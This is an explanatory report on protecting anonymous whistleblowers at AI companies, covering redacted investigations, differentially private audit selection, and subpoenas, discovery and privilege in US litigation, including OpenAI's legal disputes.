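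Investigators can't take back a detail once the wrong person has learned it, so they should start with the steps that reveal the least and go further only when the case requires it.

### Conflict check and separate files

Someone has to keep the report from reaching a person it accuses. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a report to an investigator. This check requires the names of the people involved but not the full account, so an intake form can ask for the names in a separate box. One intake officer can then keep the report from the accused, anyone who approved the disputed decision, the people who work for them, and any case-system administrator who is close to them.

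The argument for telling more people about a report is that the officer may need their expertise. The people who best understand a cyber evaluation often work for the person who runs it, and an outsider may misread the results. But the officer can ask an expert on another team a general question, such as when it is legitimate to exclude a run, without mentioning a complaint.

The officer then splits the report into two files that share only a case number. The first describes what happened, and the second holds the reporter's name, if she gave it, and anything else that could identify her, including remarks like "I objected". Only the officer who corresponds with her opens the second file.

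An investigator may reasonably want to know whether the reporter saw the events or heard about them from a friend. But answering "she was in the room" could cut the possible sources from 15 people to five, so the officer should answer only if the investigator can't settle the matter from records.

### Rewriting the allegation

The officer next writes a new version of the allegation and checks, for each detail, how many people could have supplied it.

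| What the reporter wrote | Who could have known it | What the investigator receives |
|---|---|---|
| "At Tuesday's meeting" | The five who attended | "This quarter" |
| "The head of cyber evaluations told us" | The same five | Nothing at first |
| "14 runs" | The 15 who opened the result | "Some unfavourable runs" |
| "I objected" | Perhaps one person | Nothing |

The investigator starts with one sentence: "A release report this quarter may have left out some unfavourable runs." Any of the 60 people with access to the result could have written that. The reporter should receive the rewritten version in her anonymous mailbox before anyone else sees it, because she knows better than the officer does which other people had each fact. She can also object if the rewrite leaves out the danger she wanted to report.

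OpenAI warns staff that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague. But details left out of a report can be recovered from the company's own records. An investigator who compares the raw results with the release report will find the 14 missing runs, and can then cite the records instead of the reporter.

### Widening the search

An investigator checking a report about one evaluation can ask for the raw results and release reports of every evaluation the company ran that quarter. If there were 20, someone who sees only the request can't tell which one prompted it. Collecting 20 sets of files takes longer than collecting one, which matters if the model goes on sale next week, but the investigator can read the relevant set first.

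Interviews work the same way. Questioning only the five people who attended the meeting would reveal that the complaint was about the meeting. Questioning all 15 who opened the result takes three times as long but hides the subject of the complaint. Everyone should get the same questions in the same order, beginning with how results become a release report, so that someone other than the reporter may bring up the meeting. The reporter has to be among the 15, since leaving her out would draw attention to her. Nobody should ask the interviewees who made the complaint.

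A wide search is harder on the accused than a narrow one. If fifteen people learn that someone is looking into the evaluations team, a rumour can damage a manager who did nothing wrong. The investigator may be tempted to call the search routine, but that would be a lie unless the company regularly runs such reviews. It can do so by reviewing a few randomly chosen evaluations every quarter, so that a review prompted by a complaint looks like any other.

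### The accused person's answer

The head of evaluations may have a good explanation, such as an email proving that a faulty test server spoiled the 14 runs. He can't produce that email if he is told only that "concerns" exist. Article 22 of the EU Whistleblower Directive protects the presumption of innocence and the rights of defence of people accused in a report, including the right to be heard and to see their file. OpenAI promises a process that is "fair to complainants and subjects", but its policy doesn't specify when the subject learns of the allegation or what evidence he may see.

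Telling the accused person about the allegation at the start would give him time to delete records and look for the source. The investigator should copy the records first, then tell him the substance of the allegation while there is still time to check his reply and take it into account. He needs to know which runs are missing from which report. He can answer that charge without knowing who raised it, because the evidence against him is now a log rather than the source's account.

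This doesn't work when the only evidence is the reporter's word, for example that the manager threatened her in private, because he can't properly challenge her account without knowing who she is. Waiting for a second witness protects him but may mean the report is never acted on. For *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) surveyed workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. They estimated that of the production teams where a supervisor had sexually harassed at least one worker, only 8% had a second worker who had been harassed.

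It helps to separate fixing the problem from punishing someone for it. The company can rerun the evaluation, correct the release report or delay the model in response to an anonymous tip, since none of these steps requires finding anyone at fault. Dismissing the manager does require such a finding, and he should be able to see and contest the evidence for it. If he can't do that without learning the reporter's name, and she refuses to give it, the company should drop the disciplinary case and still fix the evaluation.

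### Questions, updates and closure

The anonymous mailbox lets the investigator ask about what the report left out, but many reporters never open it. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) found that in a typical organisation in 2025, reporters returned at least once for only 31% of anonymous reports, up from 26% the year before. NAVEX sells hotline software, including the tool Anthropic uses, so this is vendor data. Since a reporter may not return, the intake form should ask the essential questions from the start, such as the model version and where the records are. Later questions should go out in one batch, each with the reason for asking and the option not to answer. OpenAI may also invite an anonymous reporter to a meeting. She can decline, and attending would normally end her anonymity towards whoever meets her.

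Updates reassure a reporter that someone is working on the case, which may keep her from giving up or going to the press. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and to give an update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances. SB 53 requires monthly updates to covered employees. But an update that names the people interviewed would be unfair to them, and a manager could file his own complaint to learn how an investigation is going. The officer should limit updates to the stage the case has reached and the expected date of the next message. Sending updates on a fixed schedule also avoids revealing when something important happened.

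The board needs enough detail to challenge management. A quarterly line such as "one report about evaluations, under review" would let an executive hide a serious danger, but the full text could identify the reporter by their writing style. Directors can instead receive the rewritten allegation and the evidence from company records, including the 14 missing runs. Even then, if the board hears of only one safety report in a quarter, any director who knows that interviews took place can link that report to the interviews.

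When the case closes, the reporter should learn whether the investigator confirmed the problem and what the company changed. The accused should get a written result, especially if the investigator cleared them. The officer should then delete the second file unless the law or a pending dispute requires the company to keep it. Privilege partly determines whether the company can withhold the rest of the investigation file from a court.

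Retaliation may come after a case is closed. OpenAI may contact people 30 to 45 days later in some cases, such as those involving harassment or retaliation, but its list of examples doesn't include AI safety concerns. A company can't check on a reporter it can't identify, but it can have someone outside the evaluations team spend the following year comparing the pay, transfers and dismissals of all 15 people who opened the result with those of their colleagues. This would also protect the 14 who didn't report anything.

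### Are anonymous reports worth investigating?

The best evidence on internal reporting comes from *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), a peer-reviewed study of nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports faced fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. The researchers gave figures from an earlier draft in a 2018 CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*. A company one standard deviation above the average in its use of the system had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. They found no sign that companies with more internal reports also had more reports to regulators.

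Stubben and Welch interpret this as managers learning of problems early enough to fix them. The data can't rule out another explanation, that well-run companies both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits. Stubben and Welch also measured companies' overall use of their reporting systems, so the result doesn't show what the anonymous reports contributed.

Vendor data allows a rough comparison of anonymous and named reports. NAVEX collected 2.37 million reports from 4,052 organisations in 2025. In the median organisation, 55% of reports were anonymous. Investigators at the median organisation confirmed at least part of 34% of anonymous reports and 50% of named ones. At another vendor, Safecall (2026), 56% of cases were anonymous.

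The true gap could be wider or narrower. NAVEX leaves out cases that closed for lack of information, and anonymous reports probably end that way more often. But part of the gap may come from the subject of the reports rather than the missing names, because people tend to report different things anonymously. Only 7% of reports of an imminent threat were anonymous, and investigators confirmed 83% of all reports in that category. Among reports of human rights concerns, 54% were anonymous, and investigators confirmed 38% of all reports in that category.

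Anonymous reports may also be confirmed less often partly because investigators put less work into them. In an experiment that strategy+business describes, company directors read a hypothetical complaint about possible accounting fraud, either anonymous or signed. Those who read the anonymous version were less likely to investigate in depth, and would have spent about $24,000 on average, compared with $40,000 for the signed one. A study of 84 chief audit executives and their deputies had similar results, according to the Journal of Accountancy, which recommends the same standard steps for both kinds of complaint. If investigators do put less work into anonymous reports, the resulting low confirmation rate will seem to justify doing so.

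A one-in-three chance that a report is at least partly true is high when checking it means comparing two sets of files and the danger is a model that can break into computers. Having few reports isn't reassuring either, since Stubben and Welch found that companies with weaker governance used their internal reporting systems less. Soltes, in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, a working paper later published as *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), tested the hotlines of nearly 250 companies with four inquiries about misconduct. One company in five had an obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line or an email address that bounced. Most companies answered promptly once a report got through, but those with recent regulatory penalties, and those he expected to have weak internal controls, were more likely to discourage anonymity.

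### When an inspection gives the reporter away

If a regulator inspects a company shortly after an employee reports it, the company may guess that someone talked. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019) analyse a wrongdoer who threatens to retaliate against a potential whistleblower if anyone intervenes. The more closely interventions follow the whistleblower's messages, the more the wrongdoer learns from them and the better he can target his threats. They propose, in part, making intervention less predictable.

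The idea goes back to *randomised response*, a survey method that the statistician Stanley Warner published in 1965. In one version, each respondent secretly rolls a die, answers "yes" on a 1 or 2, and otherwise tells the truth. A "yes" therefore doesn't prove that the respondent's true answer is "yes". The surveyor can still estimate the true share, p, because about a third of people say "yes" regardless. If 40% say "yes", then 0.40 = 1/3 + (2/3)p, so p is about 10%.

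Boudreau and colleagues argue that dice-based randomised response works poorly inside organisations, because a frightened employee can ignore the die and answer "no". If everyone does that, a "yes" again exposes the person who gives it. They had the survey system record a random subset of answers as complaints, whatever the worker said. Among 2,245 surveyed workers, this raised reports of threatening behaviour by 45%, of sexual harassment by 271% and of physical harassment by 290%, compared with direct questions. An AI company could use this method to ask how many staff have felt pressure to change an evaluation result. It would learn how common the problem is, but a single recorded "yes" would be weak grounds for investigating anyone.

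### What one report may change

Richter and Kusner apply randomness to the inspections themselves. In their model, an *auditor*, such as a regulator or an AI safety institute, receives reports about several companies and repeatedly chooses one to inspect. The auditor would ideally pick the company with the most reports since its last inspection.

The opponent is the inspected company, which wants to know only whether one particular report exists. Richter and Kusner assume that it knows every other report and the auditor's method, and sees every inspection. Always inspecting the company with the most reports offers almost no protection. If there are ten companies and no reports, each has a 10% chance of being inspected next, but a single report makes its subject certain to be inspected next.

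Their guarantee limits how much one report can change. For any set A of possible inspection sequences,

Pr(A, with the report) ≤ Pr(A, without the report) + δ,

and the same holds the other way round. This is a form of *differential privacy*, a standard way to limit what published results reveal about one person's data. The number δ (delta) applies to the whole series of inspections, so a company that keeps watching doesn't accumulate more evidence than δ allows.

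The guarantee caps what the company can gain by watching. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the engineer reported. Any rule for guessing from the inspections accuses her with some probability a if she did report, and b if she didn't. It is right with probability

½a + ½(1 − b) = ½ + (a − b)/2.

The guarantee keeps a − b to at most δ, so the inspections raise the company's chance of guessing correctly by at most δ/2. With δ = 0.1, that chance rises from 50% to at most 55%. The gain is smaller if the company starts out more certain. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that she reported, it is right 90% of the time by assuming she didn't, and the inspections can raise that to at most 91%.

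### Why random selection wastes inspections

Richter and Kusner prove that the obvious way to meet the guarantee, applying randomised response to the choice of company, is barely better than chance. In this method, the auditor picks a company at random with probability p and otherwise picks the one with the most reports.

The core of the proof is a single decision about which company to investigate. Suppose there are ten companies, and the auditor picks one at random with probability p and otherwise picks the most-reported company. One report may change a company's chance of selection by at most δ = 0.1. With no reports, each company has a 10% chance. If one company is reported, its chance rises to (1 − p) + p/10. The increase is 0.9(1 − p), which may not exceed 0.1, so p must be at least 89%. A random pick misses the most-reported company nine times in ten, so the auditor misses it at least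 0.9 × 0.89 = 80% of the time, compared with 90% if the choice were always random.

The result is the same if one company has a hundred reports and the others have none. The auditor has to pick at random 89% of the time to hide a single report, no matter how many more reports one company has than the others.

### Noisy counters

In Richter and Kusner's own method, the auditor keeps a running count of reports for each company, adds a random number from a bell curve to each count, and inspects the company with the highest total. This noise can hide a single report, which changes a count by one, but it is much less likely to hide a lead of 20 reports.

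For a single decision, the noise needs a standard deviation of

σ = 1 / (2Φ⁻¹((1 + δ)/2)),

where Φ⁻¹(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the area to its left. With δ = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(0.55) is 0.126 and σ is about 4 reports.

The same curve gives the chance of a mistake. The difference between two companies' noise has a standard deviation of √2 × 3.98 = 5.63. If one company leads a rival by ten reports, their order reverses only when the noise raises the rival's count relative to the leader's by more than 10/5.63 = 1.78 standard deviations, which happens 3.8% of the time. If nine rivals each trail by ten reports, the chance that at least one overtakes the leader is at most 9 × 3.8% = 34%. If they each trail by 20, the chance is at most 0.17%.

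This upper bound exceeds 100% for leads of six or less, so it is useless for those leads. Integrating over the leader's noise gives the actual error rate when all nine rivals are level.

| Leader's margin over each rival | Upper bound on error | Actual error | Randomised response, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 report | No use | 86% | 80% |
| 3 reports | No use | 73% | 80% |
| 5 reports | No use | 57% | 80% |
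| 10 reports | 34% | 19% | 80% |
| 20 reports | 0.17% | 0.15% | 80% |

A series of decisions needs more noise than a single decision, because the company could otherwise compare inspections over time and average out some of the noise. At every decision, the auditor draws a new random number for each count and adds the earlier ones to it, giving older numbers gradually smaller weights (1/2, 3/8, 5/16 and so on). The auditor restarts this sum after inspecting a company. For 12 monthly decisions with δ = 0.1, the noise in each count would have a standard deviation of about 5.4 reports in the first month, rising to 7.4 in the twelfth for a company not yet inspected. After that, the standard deviation grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of decisions.

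Richter and Kusner tested the method only in simulations, because they could not get data from a real auditor. In the first, they varied one company's number of reports from 0 to 128 while the others had none, with 5, 20, 50 or 200 companies in total. The noisy counters made fewer mistakes as the number of reports grew, while the error rate of randomised response hardly changed. The second simulation covered 1,000 inspections among 50 companies. One company received an average of one report per inspection, and the others averaged 0.2 each. The noisy counters did almost as well as an auditor that always picked the company with the most reports, and randomised response did much worse.

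The comparison in the simulations is somewhat unfair to randomised response. In the second simulation, Richter and Kusner had it pick at random 99.99% of the time, although they prove that 99.8% would have been enough. It would still have compared poorly at 99.8%.

### Too few reports to hide among

The second simulation produced about 11 reports for every inspection, far more than an AI regulator is likely to receive. The median organisation in NAVEX's data gets 1.65 internal reports a year for every 100 employees. At that rate, the company with 1,200 staff would get about 20 a year, on everything from expenses to bullying. Perhaps one or two would concern a dangerous model, and a regulator might never see those.

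With so few reports, the auditor can't both respond reliably and protect the reporter. A better algorithm wouldn't help, because this limit follows from the guarantee itself. With no reports, each of ten companies might have a 10% chance of being inspected next. If δ is 0.1, one report can raise a company's chance to at most 20%, and three reports can raise it to at most 40%. Setting δ to 0.5 would let one report raise the chance to 60%, but it could also raise the company's chance of guessing correctly from 50% to 75%.

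Protection also weakens each time the same person reports. If she files three reports, the cap on the company's gain rises from 5 percentage points to 15. An auditor that wants to limit her total exposure has to assume a maximum number of reports per person and add enough noise to cover them all. This is a problem at AI companies, where one worried engineer might report again whenever a new test result comes in.

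Richter and Kusner also assume that the auditor keeps the reports themselves secret. Their method hides only the choice of company, so it doesn't protect a reporter from access logs, a channel that records her name, or an inspection so narrow that it points to her. If inspectors arrive at a randomly chosen company and ask for the 14 missing runs, the random choice doesn't protect her.

A simpler approach is possible because there are so few leading AI companies. An auditor could inspect all ten every year in an order fixed in advance, so that its choice of company would reveal nothing about who had reported. The inspectors would request the same broad set of records from every company and use any reports to decide which files to read first. If a warning were too urgent to wait for the company's turn, the auditor would have to inspect out of order. It should tell the reporter beforehand, so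 that she can prepare for the company to suspect her.

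## Subpoenas, discovery and data access requests

A recipient who keeps a report safe from colleagues and hackers may still have to give it to a court, a government agency or the person it accuses. In the United States the usual tool is a *subpoena*, a formal demand for documents or testimony that a court can enforce. A lawyer in a federal lawsuit can issue one for a reporter's name without asking a judge first.

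The danger to the reporter depends on who is asking and who has the report.

| Who makes the demand | Who receives it | Main danger to the reporter |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent suing the operator | The operator | More of the operator's staff read the report, and her name may end up in court papers |
| The operator | An outside host or a nonprofit | The operator learns who she is |
| A regulator | The operator | The operator's lawyers collect and reread every internal warning on the subject |

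### What an opponent can demand from the operator

Discovery in federal court covers any unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and *proportional*, meaning that its likely value justifies the cost and trouble of producing it. A warning from staff is often relevant because it can show that the company knew about a danger. The author's name may be relevant too, because the company's opponent will want to question her, so even an opponent who shares her worries can expose her.

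OpenAI is likely to face legal demands for its internal records. On 14 October 2026, a group of state attorneys general sued the company, alleging that it misled users about the safety of its chatbot, as Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. In Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, a judge has already ordered it to produce documents about the board's brief removal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025). In a separate copyright case, a judge ordered the production of a journal kept by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). An opposing party might also obtain a manager's diary that records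 who complained about an evaluation.

A party must produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control", and control can include documents that someone else holds. If the operator's contract entitles it to the hotline vendor's connection records, an opponent can demand those records from the operator. Federal courts in California generally ask whether a party has a legal right to the documents, while many in New York ask whether it could get them in practice. A contract that bars the operator from obtaining traffic metadata therefore also gives some protection against the operator's opponents, more reliably in California than in New York. The opponent could still subpoena the vendor directly.

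Discovery can sometimes also cover employees' personal accounts. OpenAI argued that it did not control its employees' messages on X because California law forbids employers to request access to staff social media, but a New York judge granted part of the *New York Times*'s request for the messages, according to SDNY Blog's *Magistrate Judge Wang State Law Prohibiting Employers Access to Employees Social Media*.

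A *protective order* limits who may see the documents and what they may do with them. The strictest common form lets only each side's outside lawyers read them. The operator will usually ask for an order to protect its trade secrets, but it has less reason to ask for one to protect the reporter, who may not know about the lawsuit. The intake team should tell her about the lawsuit through her anonymous inbox, so that her own lawyer can ask the court to restrict access to her name.

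Courts tend to treat a protective order and the removal of names as enough to protect privacy. In November 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to give newspapers 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs. She found that OpenAI had not explained why users' privacy was at risk despite the protective order, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). OpenAI appealed to the district judge and then complied with his ruling, as it explains in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*.

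Removing a reporter's name protects her much less if she was one of five people at a meeting the report describes. Her lawyer would have to show the judge how few people could have written each identifying sentence, and ask to have those sentences removed too. The proportionality test offers little help with this. James Francis, a former magistrate judge, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Case Amplifies Legal Tension Between Discovery, Privacy* that the test weighs costs and benefits in an economic sense, and that how much a privacy right is worth is "a very odd question".

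### When deletion has to stop

An organisation may delete old records on a schedule, but once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must keep the relevant ones. If it doesn't take reasonable steps to keep them and the other side loses irreplaceable evidence, a judge can order measures to repair the harm. If the organisation meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge can tell the jury to assume the lost records were unfavourable to the organisation, or decide the case against it.

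An outside host that is not part of the dispute generally has no duty to preserve records until it receives a subpoena. The operator's duty may begin much earlier, when a lawsuit becomes foreseeable. If a report alleges that a manager threatened someone, a lawsuit is foreseeable from the day the report arrives. An operator that promises to delete every report after 90 days might therefore have to break that promise for reports that name a powerful person.

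A court can also stop a company from deleting the data of people who have nothing to do with the lawsuit. In May 2025 the court hearing the newspapers' case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, and days later refused to narrow the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025). The district judge upheld the order in June over OpenAI's privacy objections, Law360 (2025) reported. The duty to keep new logs had ended by October. Until then, someone who asked ChatGPT how to report her employer and later deleted the conversation could not be sure it had been erased.

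A self-deleting message can still be obtained in discovery if anyone keeps a copy. In October 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever to hand over a "self-deleting" document known as the Brockman memo, according to MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025). Evidence can also move from one case to another. In May 2026 the judge in the copyright case ordered OpenAI to produce sworn testimony that Altman, Brockman and Microsoft's chief executive had given in Musk's case (MLex, 2026). A reporter's name disclosed in one lawsuit may therefore reach opponents in another, unless a protective order prevents it.

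The duty to preserve also applies to the reporter, who has to keep her notes and messages once she expects to sue for retaliation. SecureDrop's advice to destroy any written copy of a codename makes sense when she first reports, but once she is considering a lawsuit, she should ask a lawyer before destroying anything.

### Who can use privilege

The company may be able to withhold its investigation file from its opponents and the reporter. In the leading case, *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), a drug company's lawyers sent managers questionnaires about suspicious payments to foreign officials, and the tax authorities demanded the answers. The Supreme Court held that the answers were privileged because employees had given them to the company's lawyers, on instructions from their superiors, so that the company could get legal advice.

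Privilege covers the communication but not the underlying facts. In the earlier example, an engineer reported that her manager had left 14 unfavourable test runs out of a release report. If she describes this to a company lawyer, the lawyer's notes are probably privileged. The test logs are not privileged, even if someone sends them to a lawyer, so an opponent can demand them or ask the manager under oath why the runs are missing.

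The attorney-client privilege covering an engineer's interview with company lawyers belongs to the company. The company can give the notes to prosecutors in the hope of lenient treatment, even if the engineer wants the interview kept secret. It can also refuse to release them for use in her own lawsuit. The lawyers usually explain this at the start of the interview, in a statement called an *Upjohn warning*.

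*In re Kellogg Brown & Root* (2014) shows how a company can use privilege to withhold files from a whistleblower. Harry Barko, a former employee of the military contractor, alleged that it had defrauded the US government in Iraq, and he asked for the files of its internal investigation. The trial judge ordered the company to produce them, reasoning that it had investigated to comply with government rules and its own policy, not to get legal advice. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. overturned the order. It held that the files were privileged if getting legal advice was "one of the significant purposes" of the investigation, even though non-lawyers, directed by the company's lawyers, had conducted many of the interviews.

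By that reasoning, a company could claim privilege over its investigation of a report made through the channel required by California's SB 53. But most leading AI companies are in California, where the federal appeals court asks whether legal advice was the primary purpose of a communication. In 2021 that court left open whether to adopt the Washington court's looser test. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, then dismissed it in January 2023 without deciding the question.

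OpenAI's decision to give its Compliance team the central role in handling reports may have weakened its claim to privilege. If compliance staff receive a report and fix the problem without asking for legal advice, it is hard to argue that the file exists for the purpose of getting that advice. The change could help a reporter who later sues, but it also makes the file easier for anyone else suing OpenAI to obtain. A company could promise not to claim privilege against the reporter, though its lawyers would worry that a court might treat any disclosure to her as waiving privilege against everyone.

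Privilege can also fail when the company's state of mind is at issue. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports that in November 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to disclose its in-house lawyers' messages about deleting data that came from a pirate library, because the messages could show that the company had infringed copyright deliberately. Ifrah Law's *Chatbots, Copyrights, and the Courts* warns that the ruling could open lawyers' messages to inspection whenever a defendant's state of mind matters. If other courts follow the ruling, a company that denies knowing who reported it might have to reveal what its lawyers knew.

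Even a successful claim of privilege can reveal who made a report. A party that withholds documents normally has to list them, often with the author, recipients, date and general subject. An entry for an email from one engineer to the legal department about "evaluation concerns" would identify her to everyone who reads the list. The company's lawyers should ask the other side or the judge to let them leave out reporters' names.

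### How an operator can try to unmask a reporter

An AI company that doesn't know who reported it can sue an unnamed defendant, usually called Doe, on a claim such as breach of a nondisclosure agreement. It can then try to trace the report back to the person who made it.

1. It asks the judge for permission to gather evidence early, because the defendant can't take part until someone identifies her.
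2. It subpoenas the host for the email address and IP address behind the report.
3. It subpoenas the internet provider for the name of the customer who had that IP address at that time.

This fails at the second step if the host never received the reporter's address. If she used Tor, the operator gets at most the address of a Tor relay.

A host outside the lawsuit has 14 days to object in writing, or until the subpoena's deadline if that is sooner. If it objects in time, it does not have to produce the disputed documents unless the operator persuades a judge to order it. It is harder to get documents from a host abroad, such as AIWI, whose servers are in Germany. A US litigant would normally have to go through the German authorities under an international convention on evidence, which is slower and allows narrower requests.

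If the host is an email or messaging company, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 also applies. It bars companies that carry or store messages for the public from disclosing the messages' contents, even in response to a civil subpoena. But it lets them give account records, such as a customer's name and login times, to anyone except the government. The government can get basic account records with a subpoena but in practice needs a warrant for contents.

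The distinction goes back to a 1979 decision about telephone records, in which the Supreme Court reasoned that callers know the phone company records the numbers they dial, so they can't expect those numbers to be as private as their conversations. It suits whistleblowing poorly, because the operator may already know what the report says and want only the account records that the act leaves open to disclosure.

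The act also has an exception that lets a provider disclose a message if its recipient consents, so an operator that receives reports through a vendor can authorise the vendor to release them. It is unclear whether a hotline vendor counts as serving the public. A nonprofit that receives a message can't use the act to refuse a subpoena for its own copy.

### The tests for naming an anonymous speaker

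The US Constitution protects anonymous speech, and many courts require evidence of a real claim before they let anyone identify the speaker. In *Dendrite International v. Doe No. 3* (2001), a software company sought the name of someone who had criticised it on a Yahoo message board. A New Jersey appeals court said the company had to try to notify the writer, identify the exact statements, state a valid legal claim and produce evidence for each part of it. The judge then had to weigh the strength of the case and the need for the name against the right to speak anonymously. Dendrite lost because it had not shown that the posts harmed it.

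In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), Delaware's Supreme Court dropped the final balancing step. It required notice to the anonymous writer and enough evidence for a jury to find in the plaintiff's favour, except on points he couldn't prove without knowing the writer's name. Cahill, a town councillor, lost because no reasonable reader would have taken the blog posts about him as statements of fact.

A California case more closely resembles an AI company suing over a leak. Machine Zone, a games company, claimed that an anonymous reviewer on the workplace site Glassdoor had breached a nondisclosure agreement by revealing confidential information. In 2017 a state appeals court refused to let the company unmask the reviewer because it had not shown that the review contained anything confidential. A company could sue much more easily over a report that quoted an unpublished evaluation, although a person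 who gave the report only to a lawyer or an official might have the trade secret immunity described earlier.

In those cases the speaker was the defendant, but a reporter may be only a possible witness in someone else's lawsuit. In 2001 a federal judge in Seattle set a higher bar for identifying such witnesses, in a case about the online company 2TheMart. The party that wants the name must be acting in good faith and need it for a central claim or defence. The name must also be directly relevant to that claim or defence and unavailable from any other source.

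Criminal investigators have to meet a much lower standard, as a different Glassdoor case shows. A grand jury, which decides whether to bring criminal charges, was investigating whether a contractor had defrauded a healthcare programme for veterans. Prosecutors wanted to identify eight people who had reviewed the contractor on Glassdoor because they might be witnesses. Glassdoor argued that the government should have to show a compelling need. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled that Glassdoor had to comply because there was no sign that the investigation was in bad faith. A host should therefore not promise to defeat every demand, even if it is willing to pay to fight them.

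Legal tests protect a reporter only if someone invokes them before the reporter's identity is disclosed. In October 2025 an anonymous account holder asked a California court to stop Meta from answering summonses that sought identifying information. They asked for an interim order first, because Meta's disclosure could reveal their identity before the judge decided, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Motion to Quash* (2025). A reporting channel should promise to warn reporters of any demand before answering it, unless the law forbids the warning.

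### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI used the lawsuit Musk had brought against it to demand documents from its critics. At least seven nonprofits received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). They included Encode, which had worked on SB 53, and The Midas Project, a watchdog whose founder, Tyler Johnston, is its only employee. Johnston and Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, also received their own subpoenas.

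Some of the nine requests to Calvin concerned links to Musk, Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The full list in thezvi's *OpenAI #15* also includes much broader requests, including one for everything about SB 53 or its potential effect on OpenAI and another for everything about OpenAI's governance. Calvin says this would have included his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

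The Midas Project had even more to protect because it had co-published *The OpenAI Files*, which drew on confidential conversations with former employees and other people close to the company. OpenAI's request covered those conversations, as Field (2025) explains in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. Johnston said the subpoena amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring.

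OpenAI denied trying to intimidate anyone. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said it wanted to uncover conflicts of interest and ties to competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Kwon also said that requests for "all" documents are standard, and that lawyers on both sides then negotiate them down. It was reasonable to ask whether Musk funded Encode, which had filed a brief supporting some of his arguments. But the requests about SB 53 and governance were not limited to Musk. Whatever its motive, OpenAI would have learned which former employees talked to its critics if Johnston had complied in full.

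The court limited OpenAI's search for evidence but did not decide whether the nonprofits' sources deserved protection. A judge had allowed OpenAI to investigate Musk's attempts to acquire it. According to Field, the judge said in August 2025 that the court was reconsidering after "having seen the scope of the discovery" OpenAI was attempting. On 29 August, a magistrate judge postponed further discovery about Musk's $97.4 billion offer and Meta's role in it, according to Koenig's *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (2025).

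Calvin objected in writing to handing over his private messages and says OpenAI never replied. To enforce the demand under the federal rules, OpenAI would have had to ask a judge, and Kwon later wrote that "discovery is now closed". As of October 2025, Johnston had also not handed over everything OpenAI wanted. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, as PBS reported in *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Musk says he will appeal, and if he wins, the parties might seek more evidence.

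The nonprofits could also have argued that the demands violated their freedom of association. In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force the NAACP, a civil rights group, to reveal its members' names, because members who had been identified in the past had lost their jobs and faced threats. Federal courts in California apply similar reasoning to private lawsuits. If a group shows that disclosure would probably scare people away, its opponent must show that the information is highly relevant and not available elsewhere. A whistleblower group could make a strong case under this test, but it would have to pay a lawyer.

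The legal cost may be the greatest danger to small organisations. Encode, which has three staff, found lawyers who worked for free, and Calvin said this saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston later tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. A nonprofit that plans to accept reports about AI companies should arrange a lawyer and insurance before it starts.

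### When a regulator asks

On 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents. The FTC confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News, which reported them in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. Curi's source said the document demands are more than 50 pages each and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies.

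A regulator's demand for company records can help a whistleblower. The company has to keep the relevant records and hand over those that aren't privileged, so she doesn't need to risk her job by copying them. If she has already told the regulator which test log matters, the regulator can request a broad set of records that includes the log without singling it out.

To answer an FTC demand, the company's lawyers have to find every relevant document, which may include anonymous reports and interview notes. People who had no part in the original investigation may then read them. If the intake officer kept the identifying details in a separate file, the lawyers can leave that file closed and ask whether the FTC needs it. As far as public accounts show, the demands don't require the company to find out who wrote an anonymous report.

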